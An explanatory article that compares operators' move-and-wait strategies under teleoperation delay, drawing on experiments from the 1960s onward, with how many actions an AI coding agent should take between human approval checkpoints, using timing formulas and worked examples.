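# Move-and-wait strategies and how many actions an AI agent should take between human approvals

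## What do a delayed robot arm and an agent awaiting approval have in common?

Move-and-wait is a way of controlling a machine whose response arrives late. The operator makes one movement, then waits to see the result before making the next. People who steer a robot arm through a signal delay tend to work this way, and their completion time then depends mainly on how many waits the task needs. AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks through software tools, can face a similar problem. If an agent must stop for a person's approval, its speed between stops may affect completion time much less than the number of stops.

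Suppose an operator on Earth wants an arm on the Moon to pick up a rock. She pushes a joystick to lower the gripper a few centimetres. The command travels to the Moon, the arm moves, and the camera picture travels back. Until it arrives, her screen shows the gripper where it used to be. If she keeps pushing, she is steering by an old picture, so she lets go and waits. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) gives a best case of 2.6 seconds for this round trip, counting only the time the signal spends travelling at the speed of light. Real links are slower. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3 seconds for the Apollo missions and a projected 4 to 14 seconds for Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. If the rock takes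 thirty small movements, an operator with the Artemis delay spends two to seven minutes waiting for the picture to change. ESA's *A helping hand for lunar exploration* (2024) describes a project, led by the doctoral student Joe Louca, to ease the delay in operating an arm that handles lunar dust and rock.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a web application to a newer version of a library, and then goes to a meeting. The developer has set the agent to Manual mode, in which it stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Almost at once it asks to run an installation command, but nobody is there to approve it. The developer comes back forty minutes later to find the question on the screen and no work done. makandra's *How to get notified when Claude Code needs your input*, a short note for developers, describes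 a similar experience of returning to an agent that had needed input only ten seconds into its task.

(Manual mode is no longer the usual arrangement. Interactive sessions in the terminal now normally start in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions in the person's place. Developers can still choose Manual mode, and organisations that apply Claude Code's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still get it unless some other setting overrides it.)

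A delayed robot arm and an agent awaiting approval both work in bursts, stopping after each one until a message arrives. The operator of an arm on the Moon waits for a signal to cross 380,000 kilometres, while the agent waits for a person who may be in a meeting. Both waits affect the finishing time in the same way. Longer bursts mean fewer stops, but more happens before anyone checks the work.

### The terms

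In *teleoperation*, a person controls a distant machine and sees the result through a communication link. The person and the machine can both be on Earth, as in ESA's *ECSAT ESTEC robotics demonstration* (2025), where engineers in the UK used a rover's arm in the Netherlands to collect small rock samples over a satellite link. Teleoperation also includes driving. In *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, Litaker, Beaton and colleagues (2025) had people drive a simulated lunar rover with delays of 0, 4, 6 and 8 seconds.

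The *delay* is the time from issuing a command, or asking for approval, until the response arrives. For the arm, this is the whole round trip to the Moon and back, because the operator needs to see what her command did. For the agent, it runs from when the request appears to when the person answers, and most of it may pass before the person notices the request. Human delays have no natural upper limit. Anthropic notes that when a developer builds Claude into their own application, a permission request can stay pending indefinitely while execution is paused. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to building agents on its platform, gives typical waits of minutes for one kind of request and months or years for another. Its sample code for approving an expense claim sends a reminder after four hours, which is 3,600 times the shortest delay that Parisi and colleagues expect for Artemis.

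A person works in a *closed loop* when they see the result of each movement in time to adjust the next one. When you pick up a cup with your eyes open, for example, you can see your hand drift left and correct it. Controlling an arm with a joystick is also closed-loop when there is no delay. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the operator as continuously comparing the target, the gripper and the place where the rock should go, and making corrections based on what she sees. An *open-loop* move has no such feedback. If you cross a familiar bedroom in the dark, you set off in what you believe is the right direction and don't know a chair is in the way until you reach it. The operator's few centimetres of descent are also open-loop, because the movement is over before she sees any of it.

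For an agent, an open-loop move is a series of actions that it carries out without feedback to the person in charge. If Claude Code makes twenty edits while the developer is in a meeting, those edits are one open-loop move by the developer. The move is open-loop only for the developer, because the agent can read the output of each command as it goes.

That inner loop is part of what makes an AI system an *AI agent*. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives the report's short definition of agents as systems that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in more detail. The model receives a description of the current state, decides on an action, executes it through a tool, observes the result, revises its plan and repeats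 the cycle. A program that reads a recipe, opens a supermarket's website and fills a basket is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only writes out the recipe.

An *action* is one operation by an agent, such as a command, an edit or a click. Some agents use a computer screen much as a person does. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that recognises a hotel-booking page and types in the destination city. Typing the city is one action and pressing the search button is another. The unit is rough, because a shell command counts as one action whether it renames a single file or a thousand. Counting actions is still convenient, since an agent's actions are separate events in a log, whereas a hand's movements blend together.

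A *checkpoint* is a point where the agent stops until a person has reviewed its work or approved what comes next. A running log that the developer may glance at is not a checkpoint, because the agent carries on whether or not anybody reads it. Automatic tests and the second model that reviews actions in auto mode may well catch mistakes, but they are not checkpoints either, because they do not make the agent wait for a person.

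*Step size* is the number of actions an agent takes between two checkpoints. An agent that asks before every action has a step size of 1, and Manual mode comes close to that for work that consists mostly of edits and commands. An agent that does a thirty-action task and reports at the end has a step size of 30. Data on how long agents work is easier to find than counts of their actions. Anthropic tracks how long Claude Code works in a "turn", the time between receiving a message and handing control back. It found that the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A turn can contain more than one step, because the agent may stop for permission partway through. If it doesn't stop, a 45-minute turn at ten seconds an action would have a step size of 270.

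### Permission before a run, review after it

People use "approval" for two different services, and it helps to keep them apart.

Approval before a run is permission to proceed, given when the person has seen a proposal but no results. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the developer reads it and may allow it, refuse it with a reason, or change it before it runs. In Cloudflare's expense example, the software checks that the amount is valid, waits for a manager, and processes the claim only if the manager agrees. The robot arm system from He and colleagues has the same approval step. The operator looks at a rock in a virtual-reality headset, the system highlights its best guess at the rock she means, and the arm stays still until she presses a button. Permission can also cover many actions at once. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the code and writes a plan, and the developer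 can approve the whole plan and let the edits run.

When a person reviews a run after it ends, they decide whether to accept what the agent did. Claude Code also has a setting for this, in which it creates and edits files in the project folder without asking and the developer reads a list of the changed lines afterwards. The person can judge the actual outcome, including every way it departed from a sensible plan, but only after the actions have happened.

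Approving a command in advance and checking its result afterwards catch different mistakes. A developer who approves each command can stop the agent from deleting the wrong folder, but can't tell whether a sensible-looking installation will fail halfway. Checking afterwards reveals both mistakes, but too late to prevent the deletion.

In practice, one stop often serves as both a review of the last run and permission for the next. A developer reads the agent's last twenty edits, finds them good and tells it to carry on, so both steps take a single wait. The lunar arm of He and colleagues works the same way. Once the arm has grasped a rock, the operator can see whether the grasp worked, and she then looks at the spot where the rock should go and presses the button again. *Externalization in LLM Agents* lists approval before execution and review after it as common patterns in working systems.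 It also adds escalation triggers, which let an agent run freely until something looks risky, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and then have it ask for a person. A trigger determines when a checkpoint happens, but the person still does some mixture of permitting and reviewing there.

### Sixty actions and a five-minute wait

The step size matters because every checkpoint adds a wait. Suppose a task takes 60 actions of 10 seconds each, and each wait lasts five minutes. The work itself takes 10 minutes. If a person approves every action, the 60 waits add 300 minutes, and the task takes five hours and ten minutes. If a person approves every twentieth action, the three waits add 15 minutes, and the task takes 25 minutes.

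In symbols, with $N$ actions of length $a$, a step size of $k$ and a wait of $w$ at each checkpoint, the total time is

$$T = Na + \frac{N}{k}\,w.$$

The step size appears only in the second term. The number of checkpoints is the same whether they come before or after the runs. With a step size of 20, there are three permissions, before actions 1, 21 and 41, or three reviews, after actions 20, 40 and 60. If each stop serves as both a review of the last run and permission for the next, there are still three, provided that the original instruction counts as permission for the first run.

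| Step size | Checkpoints | Waiting (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 300 | 310 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 70 |
| 10 | 6 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 60 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

The first increases in step size save the most time. Going from 1 to 5 saves four hours, while going from 20 to 60 saves ten minutes. Doubling the agent's speed hardly helps at the top of the table, where it would cut the task with 60 checkpoints from 310 minutes to 305.

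The five-minute wait is an assumption, but a plausible one. In *Stop Missing Claude Code Permission Prompts*, the developer zubrock (2026) complains of losing five to ten minutes each time a request goes unnoticed. This is one person's anecdote and covers only missed requests, so someone watching the screen would respond much faster. If every answer came within five seconds, approving all 60 actions would add at most five minutes in total. Ten seconds per action is fairly quick for an agent that works through a screen. Zhou, Roy and colleagues describe long tasks that often run to 30 steps and take 10 to 30 minutes, or 20 to 60 seconds a step. Slower actions would lengthen the work without changing the time spent waiting.

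On these numbers, the best step size is always the largest one, where the agent takes all 60 actions and a person checks once at the end, because the calculation leaves out errors.

Suppose the agent edits the wrong configuration file at action 3, and every later action builds on that edit. If a person reviews each action, they catch the mistake immediately and the agent loses one action, or ten seconds of work. With a step size of 20, nobody sees the mistake until action 20. If the only safe repair is a *rollback* (returning to the last approved state and redoing the work after it), the agent loses 20 actions, or three minutes and twenty seconds. With a step size of 60, it loses all ten minutes. Zhou, Roy and colleagues describe this last case as the weakness of confirming only at the end, where a single mistake can force the user to redo the entire process and double the execution time.

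One such error does not change the order of the table. Redoing the run and waiting for another review brings the total to 33 minutes and 20 seconds with a step size of 20, and to 30 minutes with a single run of 60. But the second attempt may also go wrong, and a run of 60 has three times as many actions that could fail as a run of 20. If errors are frequent enough, an agent that works in long runs will repeatedly lose ten minutes of work, while one that works in shorter runs will keep most of what it has done.

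The sum also ignores the fact that sixty edits take longer to read than one. The *fixed cost of a check* is the part that stays the same however much work is under review, chiefly the wait for the person. Longer runs spread this fixed cost over more actions, but they put more work at risk each time. How many actions should an agent take between checkpoints, given how long the person takes to respond and how often the agent's actions go wrong?

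## What do people do when feedback arrives late?

When the video from a remote arm is delayed, the operator can stop after each movement and wait for the picture to catch up, keep moving and correct mistakes afterward, or move so slowly that the old picture is never far wrong. In the early 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began to measure what people do.

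In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Sheridan and Ferrell asked people to grasp a small block with a remote hand that could only slide in two directions and close its jaws. The operators had a clear view of the hand but could not see the handle they were moving. They worked with delays of 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds and used a move-and-wait strategy. The task took longer as the delay grew, and the increase was regular enough that, under certain circumstances, Sheridan and Ferrell could predict the time with a delay from measurements made without one. Such predictions would have been hard to make if the operators had flailed at the controls.

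Ferrell studied the problem in his doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1964), and in a paper with the same title (Ferrell, 1965). In the paper, he reports that most operators spontaneously adopted move-and-wait, on both simple and complex tasks, and that it worked. He also modelled how many moves a task needs.

The hand in Ferrell's device went wherever the operator moved the handle, so it stopped when she stopped. Many arms use *rate control* instead, where the joystick sets a speed and the arm keeps going until the operator lets go. Ferrell expected people to move and wait with these arms too. McCandlish tested this on a simulated arm in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1966). His subjects turned two knobs to steer a pair of fingers across a computer screen, pick up a block and put it in a hole, with a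 delay of 0, 0.27 or 3.2 seconds.

For the first several runs, they tended to turn the knobs continuously, trying to steer the block. After some runs with a noticeable delay, they switched to moving and waiting. Most had also tried moving very slowly, which should avoid miscalculation, but they soon gave it up because they wanted to get things done. McCandlish once saw an inexperienced operator fail to wait while using a sluggish version of the arm with the 3.2-second delay. The result was what engineers call instability, in which the operator bases each correction on an old picture and so causes another error.

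The delay affected McCandlish's subjects less than one might expect. With a steady picture and the most responsive version of the arm, the average time rose from 61 seconds without a delay to 90 seconds with a 3.2-second delay, and the number of commands hardly changed, from 19 to 20. But he had told his subjects to use as few commands as possible and not to hurry, which favours waiting from the start. Also, one of the three subjects in these runs was McCandlish himself.

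He also ran the task with the screen blank except for 0.6 seconds at intervals of 4.3 seconds. Even with no delay, this raised the average time from 61 to 80 seconds, again with about 20 commands. The subjects could act accurately while the screen was dark by extrapolating from what they had last seen.

### Black's 360 trials

Ferrell's mechanical hand could do little more than slide and grip. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) asked whether people would behave the same way with an arm that moves much like their own. He used an Argonne E-2 arm with six *degrees of freedom* (independent ways of moving). The operator held a matching handle, and the arm copied his hand so closely that Black could neglect the difference. An E-2 normally pushes back on the operator's hand when it touches something, but Black switched this off, so the operator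 had only a television picture to guide him.

Black delayed the picture by running a single tape through two video recorders. The first recorded the camera's signal, and the second, about 67 centimetres further along the tape, played it back. At the tape's speed of 19 centimetres a second, the picture arrived 3.5 seconds late. Drapes hid the arm from the operator, and white noise in the operator's earphones covered the whine of its motors and the clatter of falling objects. The tapes also let Black replay every trial, time it again and count the waits.

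Black had the students stack one cube on another, move a peg from one hole to another, and place a plate with a hole in it over an upright peg. Each task had a large and a small version. The cubes were 38 or 13 millimetres wide. The pegs were always 13 millimetres thick, and the hole they had to fit was 25 or 16 millimetres wide. In each trial, Black separately timed how long the students took to get hold of the object, move it, and position it.

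Black's subjects were three male students who had never used a remote arm. They practised for four and a half hours over three days. Each then did every version of every task ten times with the delay and ten times without, for 360 trials in all. Black paid two dollars a session however long it took, so a student who worked quickly and without mistakes earned more per hour.

All three students used a move-and-wait strategy, as did everyone in Black's preliminary tests. He had given them no advice on technique, and none of them knew the earlier research. At first their moves were too large in every direction, but the overshoot shrank with practice. They carried an object across the table in large moves with little care for precision, then lined it up with many small moves, waiting after each.

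The way the students worked without the delay helps explain why they had to stop and wait when there was one. A television picture gives a poor sense of depth, so with a live picture they moved the object quickly back and forth around the target until its position looked right. They couldn't do this when each result took 3.5 seconds to appear. In the peg task, they often lowered the peg thinking it was over the hole when it was in front of or behind it.

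With the delay, all three tasks took about ten times as long in both sizes, to within 10% in four of the six cases. Black says the tenfold figure is a coincidence, because a different delay would have given a different multiple. His more general result is that average completion time rose almost linearly with the average number of waits, both for whole tasks and for their separate phases. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds. Waiting also took up nearly the same fraction of the total time in every task, whichever size the students used.

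Even small differences in the averages fit this pattern. The students took an average of 1.9 seconds longer to carry the peg towards the small hole than towards the large one, although the distance was the same. They had become more cautious as they neared the hole. One extra stop in every other trial is enough to account for the difference.

The delay affected positioning most, increasing its share of the total time while transport's share shrank. In the plate task, the size of the hole made no clear difference to positioning time when the picture was live, but with the delay, positioning took significantly longer for the small hole. Presumably a student with a live picture could correct a near miss so quickly that a tight fit added little time, whereas with the delay every near miss required another move and another wait.

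The delay also made completion times less predictable. Black divided the standard deviation of the total times by their average to compare fast and slow tasks fairly. This ratio was 1.4 times as high with the delay as without it on the large versions, and 1.5 times as high on the small ones. The number of waits varied from trial to trial by about as much as the times did, and Black thought this probably explained the extra variation.

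Waiting was difficult because a student had to hold the handle still for 3.5 seconds, and his hand drifted. Breathing alone could shift the handle enough to affect a precise alignment, and tiredness made the drift worse. The arm kept following the handle during the wait, so a student could undo a good move before he saw its result. Black recommended a brake to lock the handle during waits.

The arm could also get stuck. If a student moved the handle below the level of the table, the motors pressed the jaws against the surface so hard that the arm could move only upwards. He couldn't tell this was happening because he felt no force on his hand. Sometimes he moved and waited several times before correcting the problem, particularly if he thought he had a good position and was afraid of losing it. Waiting alone didn't give him the feedback he needed to identify the fault.

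### How long must the delay be before people pause?

Black tested only one delay, a long one. Pennington (1983), in *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, tested shorter delays of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds at NASA's Langley Research Center. Four young people steered a simulated arm to put a probe into a series of holes. They gave up continuous control for move-and-wait at every delay.

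The delay slowed Pennington's subjects but did not make them less accurate. In the easier of two control modes, the straight line he fitted to the results rises from 137 seconds with no delay to 427 seconds with a two-second delay. He had told the subjects that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they had good reason to wait. An arrow also appeared on the screen as soon as the computer received a command. Subjects found it most useful with the longer delays, because it confirmed that a result would eventually come.

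McCandlish's subjects reacted differently to a delay of almost the same length, 0.27 seconds. Two of them could not detect it and said they did not believe there was a delay.

The speed of the two machines probably explains much of this. Pennington's probe moved at 5 centimetres a second in the easier mode, so it could travel 1.25 centimetres in the quarter of a second before the operator saw it move, almost the full 1.3-centimetre radius of the hole. The fingers on McCandlish's screen moved at no more than 6 millimetres a second, so they could cover only about 1.6 millimetres in 0.27 seconds. If this explanation is right, people begin to pause when the machine can move far enough unseen to spoil the task. The delay at which that happens depends on the machine's speed and the precision required.

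Surgeons work with short delays without stopping after every movement. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (Korte, Nair and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2001 operation in which a team in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg with a delay of 155 milliseconds. *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026) cites 330 to 500 milliseconds as the upper limit of acceptable delay in such surgery. We can't tell from these limits on acceptable performance at what delay a surgeon begins to move and wait.

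Drivers can respond to a short delay by slowing down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people drive a simulated robot along a set route with a joystick, at delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. Their average speed fell as the delay grew, and the first significant drop from one step to the next came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues interpret this as drivers deliberately giving up speed for control. A few brief stops would also lower the average speed, but the paper does not include a separate count of stops.

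Even though the drivers slowed down, the robot strayed further from the route as the delay grew, and the first significant change again came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The drivers' brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in ways that earlier research had linked to heavier mental work. Drivers may therefore have been working harder even at delays too short to visibly worsen their driving.

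Chen and colleagues also conclude that drivers stop adjusting their speed at delays beyond 400 milliseconds, but their data don't establish this. They found no significant difference in speed between 400 and 500 milliseconds, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of -0.009 to 0.047. The drop between 200 and 300 milliseconds was about 0.03, which falls inside that interval, so speed may have levelled off or may have kept falling just as fast.

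Korte and colleagues saw people change from continuous movement to pausing as the delay grew. Twelve men steered the tip of a robot arm through eight gates arranged in a square, some high and some low. The experimenters added delays of up to 2.5 seconds to a video link that already took between a quarter and half a second. Once the added delay reached 1.5 seconds, the men generally began to pause often so that the picture could catch up. Their errors then stopped rising as expected, or even fell, while their times kept increasing. Pausing thus became general at a total delay of 1.75 to 2 seconds, far longer than in Pennington's experiment. The tasks also differed, since Korte's subjects had to follow a path accurately throughout, whereas Pennington's needed precision mainly at the holes.

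### When the task won't wait

Korte and colleagues wanted to measure how delay affected accuracy, and the pauses interfered with that. They tried to stop the men from pausing by giving them 90 seconds to complete the course. A beep and a signal on the screen marked when to pass each gate.

With this pacing, errors were larger than in the untimed runs and rose more consistently with the delay. Some men could not finish in time. Those with little experience sometimes went back to pausing, which kept them accurate but took them over the limit. Pacing prevents people from taking extra time to stay accurate, so the larger errors show that pausing had kept errors down in the untimed runs. Across all twelve men, the differences in error between delays were not statistically significant, but among the more experienced men, errors were significantly larger at added delays of 1.5 seconds and above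 than at one second and below.

Black's blocks stayed where they were until the student was ready, but in other tasks the person doesn't control the pace. Before the MIT experiments, Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, had people follow a moving target through a transmission delay. The target's motion combined four waves, and at full speed the fastest completed a cycle every 3.75 seconds. If someone stopped for three seconds to see the result of a movement, that wave would go through most of a cycle in the meantime.

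Move-and-wait is a good strategy when waiting only lengthens the task, but in surgery that can change. Korte and colleagues point out that if a patient starts to bleed, blood fills the area where the surgeon is working, and the surgeon must stop the bleeding and clean the area before going on. Even half a second of delay may be a problem then, because the patient's condition gets worse during the wait.

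### What a few students can show

These experiments used very small samples. Black had three subjects in his main experiment, Pennington had four in his tests of delay, and Chen and colleagues had ten. Most subjects were young, and many were engineering students or volunteers from around a laboratory.

Such samples can still establish a large effect. Each of Black's students worked both with and without the delay, so differences between people cannot explain why the delayed tasks took ten times as long. People also began to move and wait with Ferrell's sliding hand, Black's six-way arm and Pennington's simulated arm, under different instructions and across two decades, so the behavior is unlikely to be the result of one machine or one laboratory.

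Ferrell's "most" is the safer description, because three people are too few to show how rare the exceptions are. If 63% of the population would do something other than move and wait, a random sample of three would contain no exceptions about one time in twenty. Black's preliminary subjects make a figure that high less plausible, but he did not choose any of his subjects at random.

Repeating the trials does not solve this problem. In the peg task, each student positioned the peg 20 times with the delay, 10 times with each hole, which gave Black 60 measurements. If these are treated as independent, they show an effect of hole size at better than the 97.5% confidence level. But hole size affected the three students differently. When Black allowed for this, the sample was effectively three people, and the confidence level fell to somewhere above 70%.

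Beginners' results also don't show what experts would do. In the paced test, the men Korte and colleagues classed as experienced were more accurate than the novices and better at finishing in time. Some had operated remote vehicles or robots, but playing a lot of three-dimensional video games also counted as experience. A professional with years of practice on one robot arm might keep moving at delays where Black's students had to stop, or might need fewer waits for the same job.

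Black also kept his tasks short. In preliminary tests with longer ones, such as joining nuts and bolts, fatigue became the worst problem when the picture was late. His straight line comes from tasks that took a minute or so, done by people who were still fairly fresh. It also leaves out the time lost on failed trials. If a student made an error, which Black defined as a move that disrupted the task, Black stopped the trial and repeated it later in the session.

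## How does completion time depend on the delay and the size of each move?

Black's straight line relates completion time to the number of waits, but he had to run the delayed trials to count them. An engineer planning a lunar arm would rather know the time in advance. Sheridan and Ferrell had already found a way to predict it. In symbols, their prediction is

$$T = T_0 + n\,(t_d + t_r).$$

Here $T_0$ is the time the task takes without a delay, $n$ is the number of open-loop moves, $t_d$ is the delay and $t_r$ is the operator's reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds. After each move, the operator waits one delay for the picture to change and then takes 0.2 seconds to respond. If a task takes 10 seconds with a live picture and needs five moves, a 3-second delay adds 5 × 3.2 = 16 seconds, for a total of 26 seconds. Similarly, the completion time for an agent that needs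 approval is the time for the work plus a wait at each stop.

An experimenter can find every quantity on the right-hand side without running a delayed trial. The delay can be measured directly on the communication link, and $T_0$ comes from trials with a live picture. The number of moves depends on how accurately a person can move without seeing the result, relative to the accuracy the task requires. A person's accuracy on each move should be about the same whether they see the result one second later or three.

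Ferrell later modified the method, and in his 1965 paper he reports that the modified version predicted completion times accurately.

An operator who makes five moves waits four times, once before each of the four corrections that follow her initial move. If she must also see that the last move worked before she closes the gripper's jaws, she waits a fifth time. Korte and colleagues, who restate the prediction, count only the corrective movements, which would leave out the final wait. Including it seems safer, because an operator who hasn't yet seen the result of her last move doesn't know that she has finished. The choice shifts every prediction by one wait, so it doesn't affect a comparison between two ways of doing the same task.

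### How well does the equation fit?

If the number of moves stays the same, completion time should rise linearly with the delay, with a slope equal to the number of moves. Pennington's fitted line rises by 145 seconds for each second of delay, which would mean about 145 waits in a run.

McCandlish counted his subjects' commands, which allows a rough check. The subjects steered with knobs that set a speed. *Teleoperation With Time Delay* (Penin and Matsumoto, 2002), a survey for Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, points out that this kind of control takes two commands to reach a point, one to start the arm and one to stop it. McCandlish's subjects used about 20 commands, so they may have made about 10 moves. Ten waits of 3.4 seconds would add 34 seconds, and the 3.2-second delay actually added 29. The close agreement is probably partly luck, since some commands may have opened or closed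 the fingers, and subjects could sometimes have given two commands without waiting in between. It matters more that the number of commands hardly changed with the delay, because the prediction depends on that.

The equation also helps to explain Black's tenfold increase. Suppose one of his tasks took 6 seconds with a live picture and 60 seconds with the 3.5-second delay. If waiting accounts for the whole difference, the task contained about 15 waits. It would then take 24 seconds with a one-second delay, four times as long as with no delay, and 99 seconds with a six-second delay, more than sixteen times as long. The multiple could be about the same in all six of Black's cases only if the number of waits grew roughly in proportion to the time the task took without a delay. This would happen if harder tasks both take longer with a live picture and need more moves.

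Completion time also increases linearly with delay when people steer continuously along a path. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* modifies Drury's law, which relates the time needed to move along a path to the path's width. The modified law predicts this linear increase for a robot moving along a straight path. Scholcover and Gillan had found a linear effect in a 2018 experiment with a more complex tracking task.

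The prediction is wrong, though, if the number of moves changes with the delay. For example, a longer delay gives the operator's hand more time to drift, and the operator may need more corrections if each one starts from a worse position. Caution also adds moves, as when Black's students stopped more often on the way to the small hole.

Practice shortens completion times, which can hide the effect of delay. When Korte and colleagues gave people the three-dimensional course in order of increasing delay, they finished sooner with 2 or 2.5 seconds of added delay than with 1.5, probably because they had improved by the time they reached the longest delays. In a later phase, with the delays in random order, the longest delay produced the longest times. An experimenter who measures $n$ on a beginner's first day will therefore overestimate how long the same person needs a week later.

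### Distance and tolerance

To estimate the number of moves without counting them, one needs a measure of how hard the task is. Ferrell used an *index of difficulty*, the logarithm of the distance the hand must travel divided by the tolerance, which is the largest error the task allows at the end. Black reports that Ferrell found both the completion time with a delay and the number of waits to be linear functions of this index. (An early page of Black's thesis has "movement time" in place of the distance. This is evidently a misprint, because he gives the distance later on.)

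The index comes from Paul Fitts's experiments on ordinary hand movements. Fitts had people tap two targets alternately and calculated the difficulty as $\log_2(2A/W)$, where $A$ is the distance between the targets and $W$ is their width. Someone who aims for the middle of a target can be off by half its width on either side and still hit it, so the tolerance is $W/2$ and Fitts's ratio, $2A/W$, is also distance over tolerance. Doubling the distance or halving the tolerance adds one unit of difficulty, called a *bit*. According to *How Hard Is Squash?* (2023), an analysis of movement in the sport, Fitts's subjects took between 180 and 731 milliseconds per movement and averaged 10.1 bits a second.

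It may seem odd that difficulty should depend on a logarithm. *Wheeler* (2024), an article on a device for using a computer without sight, repeats a derivation by Jagacinski and colleagues that makes the reason clear. Suppose the hand always moves at a speed proportional to the distance that remains. It then covers half the remaining distance in some fixed time, half of what is left in the same time again, and so on. The number of halvings needed to get within the tolerance is $\log_2(2A/W)$. If $k$ is the constant that relates speed to remaining distance, each halving takes $\ln 2/k$ seconds, and the movement time is

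$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{k}\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{2A}{W}\right).$$

A person who moves and waits can't close the gap continuously like this, because the picture is out of date. She makes a move, sees how far she missed, and makes a smaller move to correct the error. Ferrell built a simple statistical model of this process for positioning in one dimension. It predicted the number of moves from the difficulty of the task, and its predictions agreed with the number Ferrell observed.

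### How many moves does it take to cover 200 millimetres?

A cruder model than Ferrell's is enough to show why the number of moves grows so slowly with distance. Suppose that every move misses by a fixed fraction $q$ of the distance it was supposed to cover. After one move over a distance $D$, the remaining error is $qD$. The next move only has to cover that error, so it leaves $q^2D$. After $n$ moves the error is $q^nD$, and the task is done when this is no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The number of moves is therefore

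$$n = \frac{\log(D/\varepsilon)}{\log(1/q)},$$

rounded up to a whole number. The top of the fraction is the index of difficulty. The bottom is the amount of difficulty that one move removes, about 3.3 bits if the error is 10% of the distance and 2.3 bits if it is 20%.

Suppose the operator has to move a gripper 200 mm and stop within 2.5 mm of a mark. The ratio of distance to tolerance is 80, or 6.3 bits. If she misses by 10% of the remaining distance each time, the gripper is 20 mm away after her first move and 2 mm away after her second, so she needs two moves. If she misses by 20%, it is 40 mm away after the first move, 8 mm after the second and 1.6 mm after the third, so she needs three.

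A nervous operator might instead move 20 mm at a time and check her position after each move. She needs ten moves, and the checks keep her errors from accumulating. With a 10% error, the last move leaves her 2 mm from the mark, but with a 20% error it would leave her 4 mm away and she would need an eleventh move.

The table shows how much time waiting adds for three delays, with 0.2 seconds of reaction time per wait. The error percentages are illustrative and were not measured on real operators.

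| Way of moving | Waits | Added with a 1-second delay (s) | Added with a 3-second delay (s) | Added with a 6-second delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distance, 10% error | 2 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 12.4 |
| Full distance, 20% error | 3 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| Full distance, 50% error | 7 | 8.4 | 22.4 | 43.4 |
| 20 mm at a time | 10 | 12 | 32 | 62 |

Even an operator with very poor aim finishes sooner than one who makes short, careful moves of 20 mm. An operator who misses by half the remaining distance every time still finishes in seven moves, because each move halves the error, while a 20 mm move reduces it by the same small amount each time.

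The disadvantage of moving 20 mm at a time grows with distance. If the mark is 2 metres away and the tolerance is still 2.5 mm, an operator who aims for the mark each time, with a 10% error, needs three moves, one more than before. Moving 20 mm at a time takes 100 moves. With a 3-second delay, the waits add 9.6 seconds for three moves and 320 seconds for 100.

By comparison, a hand working at the average rate of Fitts's subjects would cover the original 200 mm to within 2.5 mm in about 0.6 seconds. A robot arm may be much slower, but even if it took 3 seconds to cover that distance, an operator who needed only two moves would still spend about two thirds of her time waiting.

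A 6-second delay is realistic even for an arm in low Earth orbit. Penin and Matsumoto give at least 0.4 seconds for the signal's round trip, but data processing on the satellite and in the relay stations can bring the total to 6 seconds.

### Why real tasks need more moves

An operator's errors vary, so she will not always need the same number of moves. If her misses follow a bell curve centred on the target, with an average size of 10% of the distance, she would finish the 200 mm task in one move about 8% of the time, in two about 65% of the time, and in three almost all of the rest. The average is 2.2 moves. With a 3-second delay, that adds 7 seconds instead of 6.4.

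This variation would help explain why delay made Black's completion times less consistent. It also smooths out the steps that come from rounding up, so the average number of moves rises fairly steadily with difficulty, which is closer to the straight line Ferrell found.

Black's peg task suggests that the simple model leaves out a lot. The peg started about 163 mm from its final hole, and the gap around the centred peg was 6.4 mm in the large hole and 1.6 mm in the small one. With a 10% error, the model predicts two moves for the large hole and three for the small one, but a task that took Black's students a minute probably contained about 15 waits.

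The students had to do much more than reach a point on a line, since they had to grasp the object and then move it in three dimensions. The model also assumes that the operator can see her error after every wait, but the students could not always see theirs on the television picture. Black notes that the index is hard to work out for complex tasks, and he found it easier to count the waits.

Moving in several directions at once reduces the number of moves. If the gripper has to go 200 mm sideways, 200 mm forward and 200 mm down, an operator with a 10% error who moves in one direction at a time needs six moves, which add 19.2 seconds with a 3-second delay. If she combines all three directions in each move with the same accuracy, she needs only two moves, which add 6.4 seconds. Black's students usually combined directions, which they found comfortable and natural, and Black thought it would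 have been difficult to train them to align the arm in one direction at a time.

### When is it worth aiming more carefully?

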